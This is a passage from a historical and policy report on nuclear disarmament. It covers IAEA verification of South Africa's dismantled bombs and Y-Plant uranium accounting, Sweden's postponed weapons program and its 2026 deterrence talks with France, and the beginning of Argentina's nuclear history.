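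The team could not read every record, so it checked a random sample and then studied the periods when production had risen or fallen. It compared the plant's feed and product registers with its electricity use and with the hours that each part of the plant had run. The records agreed with each other and with the declared production. To hide a large amount of uranium, someone would have had to alter several sets of records, kept for different purposes, so that they still matched.

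South Africa would not name the foreign companies that had sold it uranium outside safeguards or hand over the shipping documents. The missing information mattered because a plant fed with slightly enriched uranium can make much more highly enriched uranium (HEU) than one fed with natural uranium. The team analysed samples and found no evidence that imported enriched uranium had gone into the enrichment plants.

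### A worked material balance

Inspectors can also estimate how much enriched uranium a plant should have produced. Enrichment does not create or destroy uranium-235, so the amount in the natural uranium fed into the plant must equal the amount in the product plus the amount in the depleted uranium left as waste, called "tails".

Suppose that the feed contains 0.711% uranium-235, the waste 0.30% and the product 90%. The feed needed for 1 kg of product is then:

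(90 − 0.30) ÷ (0.711 − 0.30) = about 218 kg

| | Total uranium | Share of uranium-235 | Uranium-235 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed | 218.2 kg | 0.711% | 1.55 kg |
| Product | 1.0 kg | 90% | 0.90 kg |
| Waste | 217.2 kg | 0.30% | 0.65 kg |

Because there is so much waste, a small error in measuring its uranium-235 content has a large effect. If the content were really 0.31%, the same feed would give about 2.4% less product. For a plant thought to have made 800 kg, that is about 19 kg. An inspector using the wrong figure would conclude that 19 kg was missing even though nobody had taken any.

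The Y-Plant's measurements were much worse than this. Its managers never measured depleted uranium carefully because they thought it had little value. Cochran (1994), in *Highly Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons*, used figures released by South African officials to work out the consequences. The plant had left about 371 metric tons of depleted uranium in some 600 cylinders, which operators had filled in layers. Its uranium-235 content had varied over the years between 0.2% and 0.6%, with an average of 0.456%. The standard error of that average was 0.071 percentage points, about seven times the error in the example above.

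Multiplying that error by the amount of waste gives an uncertainty of about 263 kg of uranium-235. Doubling it gives the 526 kg that South African officials published, a margin that should include the true value about 95% of the time. Cochran estimated that the plant's HEU should have contained about 758 kg of uranium-235, so the published uncertainty was more than two-thirds of the amount inspectors were trying to check.

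### The missing uranium

In its 1992 report, the IAEA acknowledged an "apparent discrepancy" in the Y-Plant's balance but did not say how large it was. South African officials said only that the 526 kg uncertainty was more than five times the actual discrepancy. Cochran inferred from this that the declared stock was probably 88 to 105 kg of uranium-235 short of the calculated amount, which he estimated was enough for about two bombs.

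South Africa maintained that the uranium was in the waste. Cochran replied that measuring the waste more carefully could just as easily widen the gap as close it, and urged the IAEA or the United States to accept South Africa's offer to remeasure the waste.

The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) says that discussions with plant officials and a closer study of the records eventually reduced the discrepancy. Team members made four more visits and re-examined particular periods of operation and shutdown since the plant had started. South Africa gave them copies of several thousand records, along with technical reports on the plant's unusual process. The reports described chemical losses, caused by the gas mixture and the plant's materials, that had reduced its output.

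As a second check, the team estimated how much HEU the plant could have made, given how it had run. This estimate did not depend on the poorly measured waste in the same way. In September 1993 the IAEA found it "reasonable to conclude" that the plant's possible output was consistent with the declared amount. It also judged that the uranium-235 now balanced within the normal uncertainties of such old data. The IAEA did not publish the size of the remaining discrepancy.

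Later accounting makes it plausible that some uranium had gone unmeasured. In 1991 South Africa reported that the Y-Plant had produced about 921 kg of HEU. *Highly Enriched Uranium Inventories in South Africa* (Albright, 2015) gives a total of 993 kg, with an average enrichment of 68%. Staff had recovered, identified or measured about 70 kg of this after the plant closed, including material in scrap, powders and filters.

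### Checking the bombs

Two IAEA inspectors were already in South Africa when de Klerk revealed the program, and they visited some of the main weapons buildings the next day. Teams of about twelve followed in April, June and August 1993. One member was Robert Kelley, an American nuclear weapons engineer who explains in *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme* (2020) that he was the only IAEA employee cleared to examine the bomb designs. Colleagues from countries without nuclear weapons could inspect buildings and equipment, but the IAEA could not let them learn how to build a bomb. Kelley recalls that some tried hard to find out. A Russian specialist helped him with part of the work in June.

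Many of the inspectors had spent the previous two years in Iraq, where officials had lied to them and obstructed their work. The South Africans had watched the IAEA destroy buildings and costly equipment there and feared the same treatment. According to Kelley, the two sides accepted each other within a day or two. The inspectors drove rental cars, chose their own hotels and interviewed the people who had run the program.

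South Africa's cooperation was voluntary, whereas in Iraq the UN Security Council had given inspectors the right to go anywhere at any time. The South African government issued a standing invitation to visit any place connected with the weapons program. It considered requests to visit other places case by case and granted them all. But the inspectors agreed not to investigate the military systems that might have delivered the bombs. They also agreed not to investigate foreign suppliers, because their evidence could have led to prosecutions for breaking sanctions. Kelley (2023), in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, judges that neither limit prevented the team from reaching its conclusions. However, the limit on suppliers kept the inspectors from establishing how much outside help the program had received.

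The IAEA compared Armscor's records of the uranium in the bombs with the nuclear agency's accounts, and concluded that Armscor had returned all the HEU supplied for weapons. To check the other parts, inspectors matched the identification numbers on surviving pieces against logbooks of how each weapon was built and handwritten lists from the dismantling. However, nobody had kept records of taking apart the first device or the experimental models, or of the natural and depleted uranium used in the program.

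In July 1993 IAEA inspectors watched workers fill the two Kalahari test shafts with sand and reinforced concrete plugs. The IAEA and South Africa had agreed to count the shafts as useless once reopening them was harder or more expensive than digging new ones. The team applied a similar test to the remaining bomb components, which workers had to damage so badly that restoring them would be no quicker or cheaper than designing or building new ones.

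The IAEA also recommended that South Africa destroy the remaining drawings and photographs that could reveal the design, and, after three months, the archive records. Destroying them reduced the risk of helping another bomb-maker but left less evidence for anyone who later wanted to check the findings. Kelley concludes that a state should not destroy evidence before inspectors have analysed it thoroughly. The IAEA then lost most of its own detailed records of the visits, which it had kept in Vienna and not shared with member states. Staff found some of the missing files in 2008, but a clerk destroyed them.

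### The difference between "no indication" and proof

The IAEA's 1993 report states that the team found "no indication" of sensitive bomb components still usable for weapons. According to South African History Online, the agency confirmed in August 1994 that the six bombs and the unfinished seventh had been dismantled.

These conclusions describe what inspectors found and do not prove that nothing was hidden. The 526 kg uncertainty in the Y-Plant's balance was about twenty times the IAEA's significant quantity of 25 kg of uranium-235, so the balance alone could not have shown whether one bomb's worth was missing. The case for believing South Africa rested more on the agreement between different kinds of records, the access it gave inspectors, and the lack of information pointing to undeclared plants or material.

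The 1992 inspections show how little a finding of "no evidence" can rule out. The team visited the Kalahari site, where its hosts said the air force used a metal building for storage and as a workshop. The inspectors took samples and reported "no evidence" that a nuclear device had been tested there. This was correct, because South Africa never carried out its planned test, but they did not mention the two test shafts in their report. They also visited Building 5000 at Pelindaba, which their hosts described as an abandoned facility for reactor research. Cochran identifies it as the probable site of early weapons manufacture. The inspectors reported no evidence that the declared inventory was incomplete, and they did not mention a weapons program.

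The IAEA went further in 2010 and concluded for the first time that all nuclear material in South Africa was in peaceful use. By then the country had accepted an additional protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of recorded discussions, traces these protocols to the IAEA's experience in Iraq, South Africa and North Korea. The IAEA draws such a conclusion, however, when it finds no indication of diverted material or undeclared nuclear activities, as the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* explains.

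Inspectors and South African staff spent years estimating small amounts of HEU in thousands of waste drums, and finished in 2012. Kelley regards the waste as an accounting problem that gave no reason to fear a new weapons program. The IAEA had already ended its special monitoring of the former weapons buildings and equipment in 2004.

### The uranium South Africa kept

Joining the NPT did not require South Africa to give up the uranium it had made for bombs, as long as it used the material peacefully and under safeguards. In practice, other governments do not treat all countries alike. The IAEA removed tons of nuclear material from Iraq after the 1991 war, and the United States later took even a storage cylinder of uranium compound out of Libya. Kelley says South Africa was treated differently because it had earned trust.

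South Africa used part of the uranium as fuel for Safari-1, its research reactor. It used another part to make molybdenum-99, the source of the isotope that hospitals use most often in diagnostic scans. Operators place small pieces of uranium, called targets, in the reactor and later extract the molybdenum. At one point Safari-1 supplied 20–25% of world demand.

This work consumed only a small part of the HEU, and most of what went into the reactor remains in used fuel and targets. South Africa keeps the exact size of its stock secret, but Albright estimated it as of the end of 2014:

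| Type of HEU | Estimated amount |
|---|---|
| Unused, enriched to 80–90% | 220–250 kg |
| Unused, enriched to about 45% | 0–75 kg |
| In used fuel and targets | 395–525 kg |
| Total | 700–750 kg |

The unused uranium in the top row would be enough for about four bombs of the old South African design.

American officials fear that terrorists could steal the highly enriched uranium South Africa kept. BusinessTech's *South Africa refuses to let go of its nuclear explosives*, which summarises an investigation by the Center for Public Integrity, reports that President Obama twice raised the matter with South Africa's president. The South African government says it is keeping the uranium to produce medical isotopes. American officials reply that it no longer needs highly enriched uranium for this.

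The American argument has become stronger over time. Safari-1 stopped using HEU fuel in 2009, and by then its operators had begun making isotopes from low-enriched targets. Albright thought South Africa was probably still using some HEU targets in 2014, because regulators in some customers' countries had not yet approved isotopes made with low-enriched uranium. This would explain a delay in giving up the HEU but not a permanent refusal. He suggested that South Africa sell the unused HEU to the United States or France, or exchange it for the low-enriched uranium it was already importing.

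South Africa also objects on principle. Its diplomats argue that the NPT protects the right of members to enrich uranium for peaceful purposes, and they resist new limits on countries without nuclear weapons while others keep their arsenals. The country kept enriching uranium after it gave up the bomb. In 1992 IAEA inspectors found a second, larger plant that made reactor fuel, and a laser enrichment project under development. The treaty allowed both under safeguards. South Africa has been willing to return American-supplied material, and in 2011 it sent back the last of the American HEU, in 49 used fuel assemblies.

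South Africa also kept the knowledge it had gained from the program. Kelley judged that Somchem, the explosives and propellant factory where the early bomb work took place, still had the equipment, computer codes and experienced staff to start a more advanced weapons program quickly. In 1993 inspectors found that the former bomb factory was making powerful magnets of a kind used in uranium centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium by spinning it. Kelley thinks this work may have helped the network of A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani metallurgist who sold enrichment technology to several countries. He did not expect South Africa to rebuild its own bombs, partly because they were so primitive.

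### A choice that each government makes again

South Africa could therefore return to nuclear weapons more easily than a country that had never built them. Its unused HEU metal would let it skip the slowest step, enriching uranium, but it would still have to build new bombs, and moving the uranium would probably alert inspectors.

Pretorius (2024), in *Staying the course*, argues that for this reason nuclear disarmament is better understood as a process than as a single moment. She says the order and timing of the first steps were especially important because they constrained people who might have reversed the decision. De Klerk's choice to dismantle first and disclose later fits this argument well. Pretorius argues that governments since then have stayed on the same course after weighing its advantages and disadvantages.

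Later governments added to South Africa's original commitment by accepting the additional protocol in 2002 and ratifying the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in February 2019. ICAN, the campaign that promoted the treaty, records in *South Africa* that the government submitted a formal declaration in February 2021 confirming that it had once possessed nuclear weapons. Such commitments make it politically harder to go back. But South Africa has not given up its remaining HEU, and a future government could weigh the benefits and drawbacks differently.

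## Sweden: a weapons option postponed until it was given up

Unlike South Africa, Sweden never built a bomb, because its government kept putting off the decision. By the time Sweden signed the NPT in August 1968, most of the people who had pressed for nuclear weapons had stopped doing so.

Two of the four conditions explain little in Sweden's case. Sweden had no change of regime. It was a democracy throughout, and the Social Democrat Tage Erlander was prime minister from 1946 to 1969. It also made no bargain with a neighbor. The state controlled the program, but building weapons needed the approval of the elected parliament, the Riksdag, where the parties disagreed. The role of a security guarantee is harder to judge, because the United States apparently never told Sweden that it had one.

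Thomas Jonter, a Swedish scholar of international relations, has studied the program in the archives of the organisations that ran it. In *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb* (2019), he gives several causes for the program's end but finds it hard to imagine the same outcome without Erlander's handling of the issue.

### A power program that could also supply weapons

A few weeks after the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, Sweden's military leaders asked the new defense research agency, FOA, how the country might use the technology. FOA's main task at first was to find out how Sweden could protect itself against a nuclear attack, but it was also interested in making a bomb from the start. Its first report, in 1948, was optimistic. Sweden had capable scientists and large but low-quality uranium deposits, and the main obstacle was the cost of the plants.

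In 1947 the government founded AB Atomenergi to develop civilian nuclear power. The state owned four-sevenths of the company, and 24 Swedish firms, mainly in energy, mining, steel and engineering, owned the rest. FOA and the company agreed in 1949 to work together. According to Jonter's study for the Swedish Nuclear Power Inspectorate, FOA took charge of the weapon itself and of research into its effects. AB Atomenergi was to provide the plutonium, which meant building reactors and a reprocessing plant and making the reactor fuel.

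Both organisations did research on plutonium, for different reasons. FOA wanted to turn it into metal, the form required for a bomb. AB Atomenergi wanted to separate it from used fuel and put it back into reactors, which would get more energy out of Sweden's uranium. The reprocessing plant therefore had a civilian justification, although the weapons plan also depended on it.

Sweden chose heavy-water reactors because of the fuel it could obtain. The United States restricted exports of enriched uranium, and Swedish planners had ruled out building an enrichment plant. But Sweden had some of the largest uranium deposits in the Western world, and heavy-water reactors could use this uranium without enrichment. The same reactors could supply both electricity and weapons-grade plutonium, so Sweden would not need separate military reactors and the Riksdag could decide about weapons later.

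Swedes called this policy "the Swedish way", although heavy-water reactors were a common choice in the 1950s. Its main attraction was self-sufficiency, which also mattered for weapons because a foreign supplier could insist on inspections. One of AB Atomenergi's tasks was to find heavy water that came without inspections. The company intended to import it from Norway but could not be sure of getting enough, so Sweden also planned its own plant at Ljungaverk, in the north.

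In 1955 FOA concluded that Sweden could build a nuclear weapon once it had plutonium. Its scientists designed a program for 100 tactical weapons, for use against military forces such as an invading army. Each would have needed about 4 kg of plutonium, or some 400 kg in total. South Africa's program, by comparison, stopped at seven bombs.

### What Sweden had in 1968 and what it lacked

By the time Sweden signed the NPT, Jonter writes, FOA and AB Atomenergi had in principle assembled all the resources for making nuclear weapons. In practice, several parts of the production chain were missing:

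| | What Sweden had | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium | Large deposits, an extraction plant and a fuel factory | |
| Reactors | Ågesta, near Stockholm, which ran for civilian purposes only | A second heavy-water reactor in operation; Marviken never went into production |
| Heavy water | Norwegian and American supplies for Ågesta | A supply for making weapons plutonium; nobody built the Ljungaverk plant |
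| Plutonium | Research on separating it and turning it into metal | A reprocessing plant |
| Warhead | Design studies at FOA | A finished device |
| Delivery | Plans to use two Swedish fighter aircraft, the Lansen and the Draken | The technical work to carry out those plans |

The largest gaps were in the supply of plutonium. Jonter's estimate that Sweden could have produced weapons within a few years therefore assumes a government willing to pay for a reprocessing plant and find more heavy water. He concludes from the slow progress that even a country with its own nuclear industry needs a long time to build a bomb, which in a democracy gives opponents time to organise.

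### The first postponement

Until the mid-1950s only a small circle of politicians, officers and scientists discussed Swedish nuclear weapons. That changed in 1954, when the commander-in-chief, Nils Swedlund, published a defense study, ÖB-54, that called for Sweden to acquire them. Swedlund wanted them mainly for use against an invasion but thought they could also deter one.

The political parties now had to take a position. In 1955 the Conservatives favored the bomb, the Liberals leaned toward it, and the Centre Party was undecided. The governing Social Democrats were divided. Their women's federation, led by Inga Thorsson, belonged to a pacifist wing that opposed any expansion of the armed forces, and the federation became the bomb's strongest opponent.

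Erlander at first favored acquiring nuclear weapons. He had studied physics at university, and a friend from those years, the physicist Torsten Gustafson, advised him on nuclear matters. But he wanted his party to agree on a position before he negotiated with the other parties, and it could not. When the party board took up the question in February 1956, he proposed to wait. He argued that the government did not yet know enough about producing the weapons, and that a Swedish decision to build them would complicate the disarmament talks between the United States and the Soviet Union and probably encourage other countries to do the same.

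Under his proposal, supporters could go on with the technical preparations, while opponents could campaign and hope for progress in the talks. The board agreed to wait until 1958, although Thorsson and a cabinet minister, Ulla Lindström, left the meeting in protest.

In 1956 the delay held Erlander's party together and left the outcome open. He was probably not using it to end the project at this stage. Jonter dates his first doubts to 1957, and Erlander told his foreign minister, Östen Undén, only in 1961 that nuclear weapons would make Sweden more vulnerable.

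### "Protection research" as cover

By 1958 Swedish scientists were confident that they could build a bomb. The government put forward two research plans. The "device program" was for developing a weapon, if the Riksdag voted to acquire one. The "protection program" was for defending the country against a nuclear attack and included research on civil defense and on other countries' weapons.

Erlander's government recommended the protection program, arguing that it was too early for a final decision. In July 1958 the Riksdag gave FOA more money for protection research. The Liberals and the Centre Party agreed with the delay. The Conservatives said they wanted tactical nuclear weapons, but they did not ask for a final decision either.

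That December Erlander set up and chaired a party committee with members from both sides of the argument. At the end of 1959 it concluded that the Riksdag could wait until at least the mid-1960s to decide. It also tried to separate defensive from offensive research and ruled out work aimed directly at making nuclear weapons.

This rule was hard to apply because the two kinds of research overlap. To plan shelters, for example, scientists need to know how powerful an enemy's bomb might be, and studying how bombs work can help them estimate that. FOA went much further, studying weapon designs and calculating what they might cost to produce. Jonter concludes that protection research served in practice as a cover for preparations that would let Sweden move quickly if the policy changed.

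AB Atomenergi's work is even harder to describe as protection, because it would not have helped anyone survive an attack. The company carried out eight investigations into which reactor to use for producing weapons-grade plutonium. Jonter places two of them between 1956 and 1959 and the other six between 1960 and 1968, after the committee had ruled out work aimed at making weapons. In 1965, FOA carried out another major study of the technical conditions for weapons production, which had no protective use either.

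Members of the Riksdag knew, however, that the government was keeping the choice open, and they supported this policy of "freedom of action" for several years, so FOA did not simply deceive them. The protection program allowed a divided parliament to pay for nuclear research without voting for a bomb. It brought Sweden closer to having a weapon but also gave the bomb's supporters a reason to accept another delay.

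### How support fell away

Opponents of the bomb used the time to campaign. Thorsson organized grassroots meetings. Labor unions, churches, temperance groups and peace groups began to speak out. In 1958, 21 well-known authors, academics and church leaders signed a petition that became the basis of the Action Network Against Swedish Nuclear Weapons. The network sent prominent academics and cultural figures to public debates. It did not let communists speak on its behalf, fearing that critics would use them to discredit it. Between 1954 and 1959, Swedish newspapers and magazines published nearly 3,000 articles on the issue.

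Swedish public opinion turned against acquiring nuclear weapons while the decision was postponed. In 1957, 40% of Swedes were in favor, 36% were against and 24% were unsure. By 1965, 17% were in favor, 69% were against and 14% were unsure.

It is hard to say how much of this change the campaigners caused. Erlander had deliberately stepped back from the debate, which left room for critics in his own party, including his foreign minister, Undén. Undén promoted disarmament at the United Nations, where in January 1957 Sweden proposed a moratorium on nuclear tests. Jonter thinks Undén greatly influenced Swedish opinion.

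The armed forces also became less united, partly over money. The army and navy expected the air force to receive most of the nuclear funds and feared for their own budgets. The air force had doubts too, because paying for nuclear weapons might mean cutting back or cancelling a new fighter aircraft.

Swedish planners began to reconsider what nuclear weapons were for as President Kennedy's administration moved away from massive retaliation, the doctrine of using them to destroy enemy territory early in a war. The planners still wanted to keep the option open, but in 1965, eleven years after ÖB-54, the commander-in-chief called the decision a political matter and asked only for money to continue nuclear research.

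By then the government had publicly committed itself to disarmament, and a decision to build the bomb would have wrecked that policy. Undén had appointed Alva Myrdal, a sociologist and diplomat, to develop a disarmament program, and in 1962 Sweden joined a new eighteen-nation disarmament committee in Geneva. Myrdal received the Nobel Peace Prize in 1982 for her work.

Because Sweden delayed, these changes had time to happen before it had any weapons to give up. The delay also spared the bomb's supporters a public defeat, since they could keep saying the choice was open while they lost interest in it. But delay could also have ended with Sweden building weapons. If relations with the Soviet Union had become much worse in the early 1960s, the preparations made under the protection program would have helped Sweden build them sooner.

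### Cheap fuel and American missiles

American policy at first pushed Sweden toward plutonium. Because the United States was unwilling to export enriched uranium, Sweden chose reactors that did not need it, which were also well suited to producing plutonium for bombs. At the end of the 1950s the Americans changed course and lowered the price of enriched uranium. This made light-water reactors, which use ordinary water and slightly enriched fuel, much cheaper to run.

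The lower price of American enriched uranium was meant to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Weapons-grade plutonium is harder to get from the used fuel of a light-water reactor, and any country that bought the uranium had to agree not to use it for weapons. Sweden decided that heavy-water reactors were too expensive for civilian power compared with light-water reactors, which had replaced them by the mid-1960s.

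The weapons plan had relied on the civilian program to pay for much of what a bomb required. Once heavy-water reactors no longer made economic sense, a government that wanted plutonium would have had to keep them running to produce it and defend the cost in the Riksdag. The United States achieved this without threats. It later took the opposite approach with South Africa and cut off reactor fuel, which gave the enrichment plant there a civilian use.

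Sweden also came to depend on American weapons. Defense cooperation between the two countries deepened in the second half of the 1950s, and the United States eventually allowed Sweden to buy and manufacture American missile systems. According to Jonter, this gave American leaders leverage to persuade Sweden not to build the bomb. They feared that if a peaceful democracy acquired nuclear weapons, many other countries would follow. By 1960 the US government had a firm policy against a Swedish bomb.

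### The guarantee that nobody announced

The same government was also prepared to defend Sweden. A 1960 paper by the National Security Council, which advises the president, stated that if the Soviet bloc attacked Sweden alone, the United States should be ready to help, acting with other countries through NATO or the UN. Jonter knows of no evidence that American officials told the Swedish government this. Swedish military leaders nevertheless seem to have noticed a change in American attitudes, and they took it to mean that the American nuclear umbrella now covered their country.

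The belief could have influenced Sweden even if nobody made a promise, because armed forces plan according to what they expect other countries to do. Swedish officers had some grounds for it, since the United States was supplying them with missiles and had an obvious interest in keeping Sweden out of Soviet hands. Military support for the bomb also weakened in the years after 1960, which fits this explanation. Jonter writes that the belief made it easier for the military, and for supporters of the bomb such as the Conservative Party, to give up their plans. The lack of a written promise does not rule out private hints, because Sweden was officially neutral and both governments had reason to keep any such understanding off the record.

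There are several reasons to doubt that the guarantee was decisive. Under the American paper, the United States would only be prepared to help, and only as part of a wider response, which was less than an alliance would have required. The United States could also have dropped the policy without telling anyone, so Swedes who counted on it could not be sure it still held. Erlander had also proposed the first delay in 1956 and begun to have doubts in 1957, before the paper existed. When he explained his change of mind to Undén in 1961, he cited the danger nuclear weapons would pose to Sweden and to international security.

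The officers who believed in the umbrella may also have found this convenient, since many of them already wanted to spend the money on something else. Jonter himself does not include the umbrella in his summary of the main causes, which lists public opposition, the conflict between civilian nuclear power and the weapons option, and American efforts to discourage the bomb.

The belief in American protection probably mattered more to people who had wanted the bomb than to those who decided against it. Erlander and his party had other reasons to refuse. The officers and the Conservatives still needed an answer to the Soviet threat that had led Swedlund to ask for nuclear weapons, and American protection gave them one. Levite and Dalton are right that the United States intended a tacit commitment, but this does not establish how much the Swedish government knew about it. American officials also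 could not use the commitment as leverage, because they had never made Sweden a promise that they could threaten to withdraw.

### Showing that the work had stopped

Sweden had to show that it had stopped preparing for weapons it had never built, whereas South Africa could show inspectors melted-down bomb cores and damaged components. After Sweden and the other members of the European Union signed an additional protocol with the IAEA in 1998, the Swedish Nuclear Power Inspectorate commissioned Jonter, a historian, to investigate the old weapons research and help it show the IAEA that all the research had ended.

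Jonter searched the archives and interviewed participants. He also listed the places where AB Atomenergi had handled nuclear material and the amounts of plutonium, uranium-235 and heavy water it held between 1947 and 1972. The inspectorate planned to add his report to Sweden's official declaration under the protocol, and paid him to develop a method that other countries could use to study their own nuclear past.

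Sweden had an advantage over South Africa, whose officials had shredded most of the weapons program's papers. But the inspectorate was not a neutral sponsor, since it wanted to show that the work was over. It described the survey as political and structural rather than technical. Jonter states that the conclusions are his own. Inspectors can use a history like this to work out where to look and how much material to expect, but they still have to measure the material themselves.

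### From neutrality to NATO's nuclear exercise

Sweden applied to join NATO after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and became a member in 2024. Article 5 of the NATO treaty, under which members treat an attack on one as an attack on all, now gives it the written guarantee it lacked in the 1960s.

At first, General Michael Claesson, the head of the armed forces, said in an October 2025 interview that Sweden, as part of NATO's deterrence system, needed no further arrangement involving nuclear weapons. He also denied rumors of a new weapons program, saying that "there is no plan to restart that right now" (Allen, 2025, *Sweden's Top General Sets Record Straight on Rumors Over Nuclear Weapons Program*).

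Three months later the prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, revealed that Sweden was talking to France and Britain about nuclear weapons cooperation. According to Breaking Defense's *Sweden eyes Franco-British nuclear weapons cooperation* (2026), he said the talks were at a very early stage and gave no concrete proposals.

Sweden also takes part in NATO's nuclear planning and training. The Swedish Government Offices' announcement *Sverige deltar i Steadfast Noon* (2026) states that Sweden would send Gripen fighters and military personnel to Steadfast Noon, the alliance's annual nuclear exercise, starting on 13 October 2026. NATO membership does not require this. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Norge dropper Natos atomvåpenøvelse* (2026) reports that Norway stayed out of the 2026 exercise in Italy, although Norwegian F-35 fighters had taken part for the first time the year before.

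### What France and Sweden agreed in 2026

On 2 March 2026 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, announced a policy of "forward deterrence" and offered to discuss it with individual European countries. The policy allows France to send nuclear-armed aircraft to allied countries temporarily (Leicester and Corbet, *France to supply Sweden with 4 frigates*, 2026). Partners can join French deterrence exercises and support them with conventional forces.

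In a joint statement, Sweden and Denmark accepted the offer of talks. Their prime ministers described NATO membership as the foundation of Europe's nuclear and conventional deterrence, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Sweden and Denmark in dialogue with France on deterrence*.

French and Swedish officials then set up a nuclear steering group, which first met in Paris on 23 April. The French president's office and the Swedish prime minister's office chaired it jointly. The Swedish Prime Minister's Office's *Sweden and France held a meeting in the Nuclear Steering Group* (2026) states that the two countries had established a roadmap but does not describe its contents. In June the two countries also issued a declaration on "total defense", the preparation of a whole society for war. That declaration, Regeringskansliet's *Joint declaration of intent for cooperation*, refers to Macron's March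 speech as part of its background.

The best-known agreement dates from Macron's visit to Stockholm on 31 August 2026. Regeringskansliet's *Sverige och Frankrike fördjupar försvarssamarbetet* (2026) records that he and Kristersson attended a signing ceremony there. Sweden was buying four French frigates for €4.3 billion. The defense publisher Janes reports that the two defense ministers also signed a framework agreement on defense cooperation that day.

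Both governments described the framework agreement in general terms. The French presidency's announcement, *Déplacement en Suède* (Élysée, 2026), says it covers operations, military capabilities and industry. *Sweden announces purchase of French frigates, deepens defense ties with France* (Xinhua, 2026), citing the Swedish government, lists security policy, operational cooperation, procurement and industrial development. Neither description mentions nuclear weapons, although "security policy" could include them. Xinhua treats the nuclear dialogue as a separate development. French officials told Leicester and Corbet that they expected the leaders to discuss Sweden's part in forward deterrence during the same visit.

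The dialogue has since led to military training. From 16 to 18 November 2026, Rafale fighters from France's Strategic Air Forces, the part of its air force that carries nuclear weapons, flew with Swedish Gripens over northern Sweden. The Swedish Armed Forces' *Excalibur* calls this the first exercise under the forward deterrence framework and says it did not involve nuclear weapons.

France and Sweden have announced a nuclear dialogue, a roadmap and a joint exercise, but no French promise to use nuclear weapons in Sweden's defense. France is not giving Sweden nuclear weapons or any say in their use, as Defence24's *France and Sweden are getting closer. The frigates are just the beginning* points out. With France, therefore, Sweden again has to judge an ally's intentions for itself, as its officers did in the 1960s.

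Sweden began these talks less than two years after it joined NATO, so a written guarantee did not end its interest in further protection. Doubt about the United States is one likely reason. Leicester and Corbet report that American officials were pressing European allies to strengthen their own defenses as the United States turned its attention elsewhere, and Macron wants Europe to rely less on the Americans. If confidence in American protection helped Sweden give up the weapons option in the 1960s, losing that confidence could lead it to reconsider.

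### The new debate about a Swedish bomb

Jimmie Åkesson has called for Sweden to revive its nuclear program and consider building its own weapons, according to Zhuravlov's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg news agency article. Åkesson leads the Sweden Democrats, the second-largest party in parliament as of August 2026.

The government has not gone that far. Kristersson told voters he was very afraid that democracies might give up their nuclear weapons while dictatorships kept theirs. The defense minister, Pål Jonson, said there were no plans to station nuclear weapons in Sweden, but that in a war the government would have to consider any option that could ensure the country's survival. Finland went further in June 2026, lifting its 1987 ban on importing, transporting and storing nuclear weapons.

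Public opinion on a Swedish bomb is almost the same as it was in 1965. In a poll by the firm Novus in early 2026, about 17% of Swedes supported developing nuclear weapons and 68% were against, compared with 17% and 69% in 1965. The two polls may have asked different questions, but there is no sign that Russia's war in Ukraine has greatly increased support. Swedes are more open to relying on other countries' weapons. In a 2025 Novus poll, about 41% supported allowing allied nuclear weapons on Swedish territory and 55% were against.

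Sweden still has a disarmament movement. On 11 November 2026, a research center named after Alva Myrdal held an event on nuclear deterrence at the Swedish parliament, together with a group of physicians who oppose nuclear weapons and the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2026). But the movement has less influence on policy than it had in the 1960s. Sweden has declined to ratify the treaty banning nuclear weapons, which South Africa joined in 2019.

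A new Swedish program would also start from further back than the one that ended in 1968. Sweden never built a reprocessing plant, and it gave up the heavy-water reactors that were to supply the plutonium. Unlike South Africa, it has no highly enriched uranium left over from an earlier weapons program. Erlander could keep the choice open for years because Sweden had not yet signed the NPT, but a government that wanted the same freedom today would have to withdraw from the treaty or break it.

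## Argentina: secret enrichment and the return to civilian control

Argentina built an enrichment plant in secret and began building a reprocessing plant, whereas Sweden designed a bomb program but never built a plant to supply its plutonium. Nobody has found an Argentine order to build a bomb, so the country's intentions are still disputed.

The National Atomic Energy Commission (CNEA), which President Juan Perón's government founded in 1950, ran nearly all of Argentina's nuclear work. Its head reported directly to the president. Naval officers led the commission until 1983, though most of its staff were civilians. The commission was unusually stable. *Rethinking Nuclear Cooperation in Argentina's and Brazil's Competition for Prestige, 1972–1980* (2022) counts four heads of CNEA during a period when the country had sixteen presidents.

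### Reactors, suppliers and the wish for independence

Like Sweden, Argentina chose reactors that run on natural uranium and heavy water. Its planners thought enrichment was "beyond the reach of countries like ours" and expected heavy water to be easier to buy than enriched fuel. The German firm Siemens built Atucha I, Latin America's first nuclear power reactor, which started up in 1974. A Canadian company supplied Argentina's second, at Embalse. CNEA's plan for 1975–1985 called for five power reactors and every plant needed to make and reprocess their fuel, at a cost of about $5.5 billion.

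The plan predated the military government that tried to carry it out. Dunlap (2017) argues in *Parallel Power Play*, a history based on Argentine and Brazilian archives, that the junta that seized power in March 1976 gave CNEA much more money but left its goals largely unchanged. The junta's forces also kidnapped 25 of CNEA's staff, 15 of whom are still listed among the disappeared. On the day of the coup, a naval captain had nine specialists in reprocessing and plutonium taken from CNEA's headquarters at gunpoint, and their captors tortured them. This suggests that the junta was not in a hurry to obtain plutonium, since it would then have had good reason to keep them at work.

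Foreign suppliers were meanwhile becoming stricter. India's 1974 test had used plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor. "The only thing the Indian bomb did for us was complicate our lives terribly," said Mario Báncora, who ran CNEA's reactor division. In late 1976 Canada began demanding that Argentina join the NPT and accept safeguards on all its nuclear work as a condition for carrying out contracts already signed. The American export law of 1978, which also affected South Africa, then cut off enriched uranium for Argentina's research reactors. CNEA had just agreed to build a research reactor for Peru, which would need the same kind of fuel.

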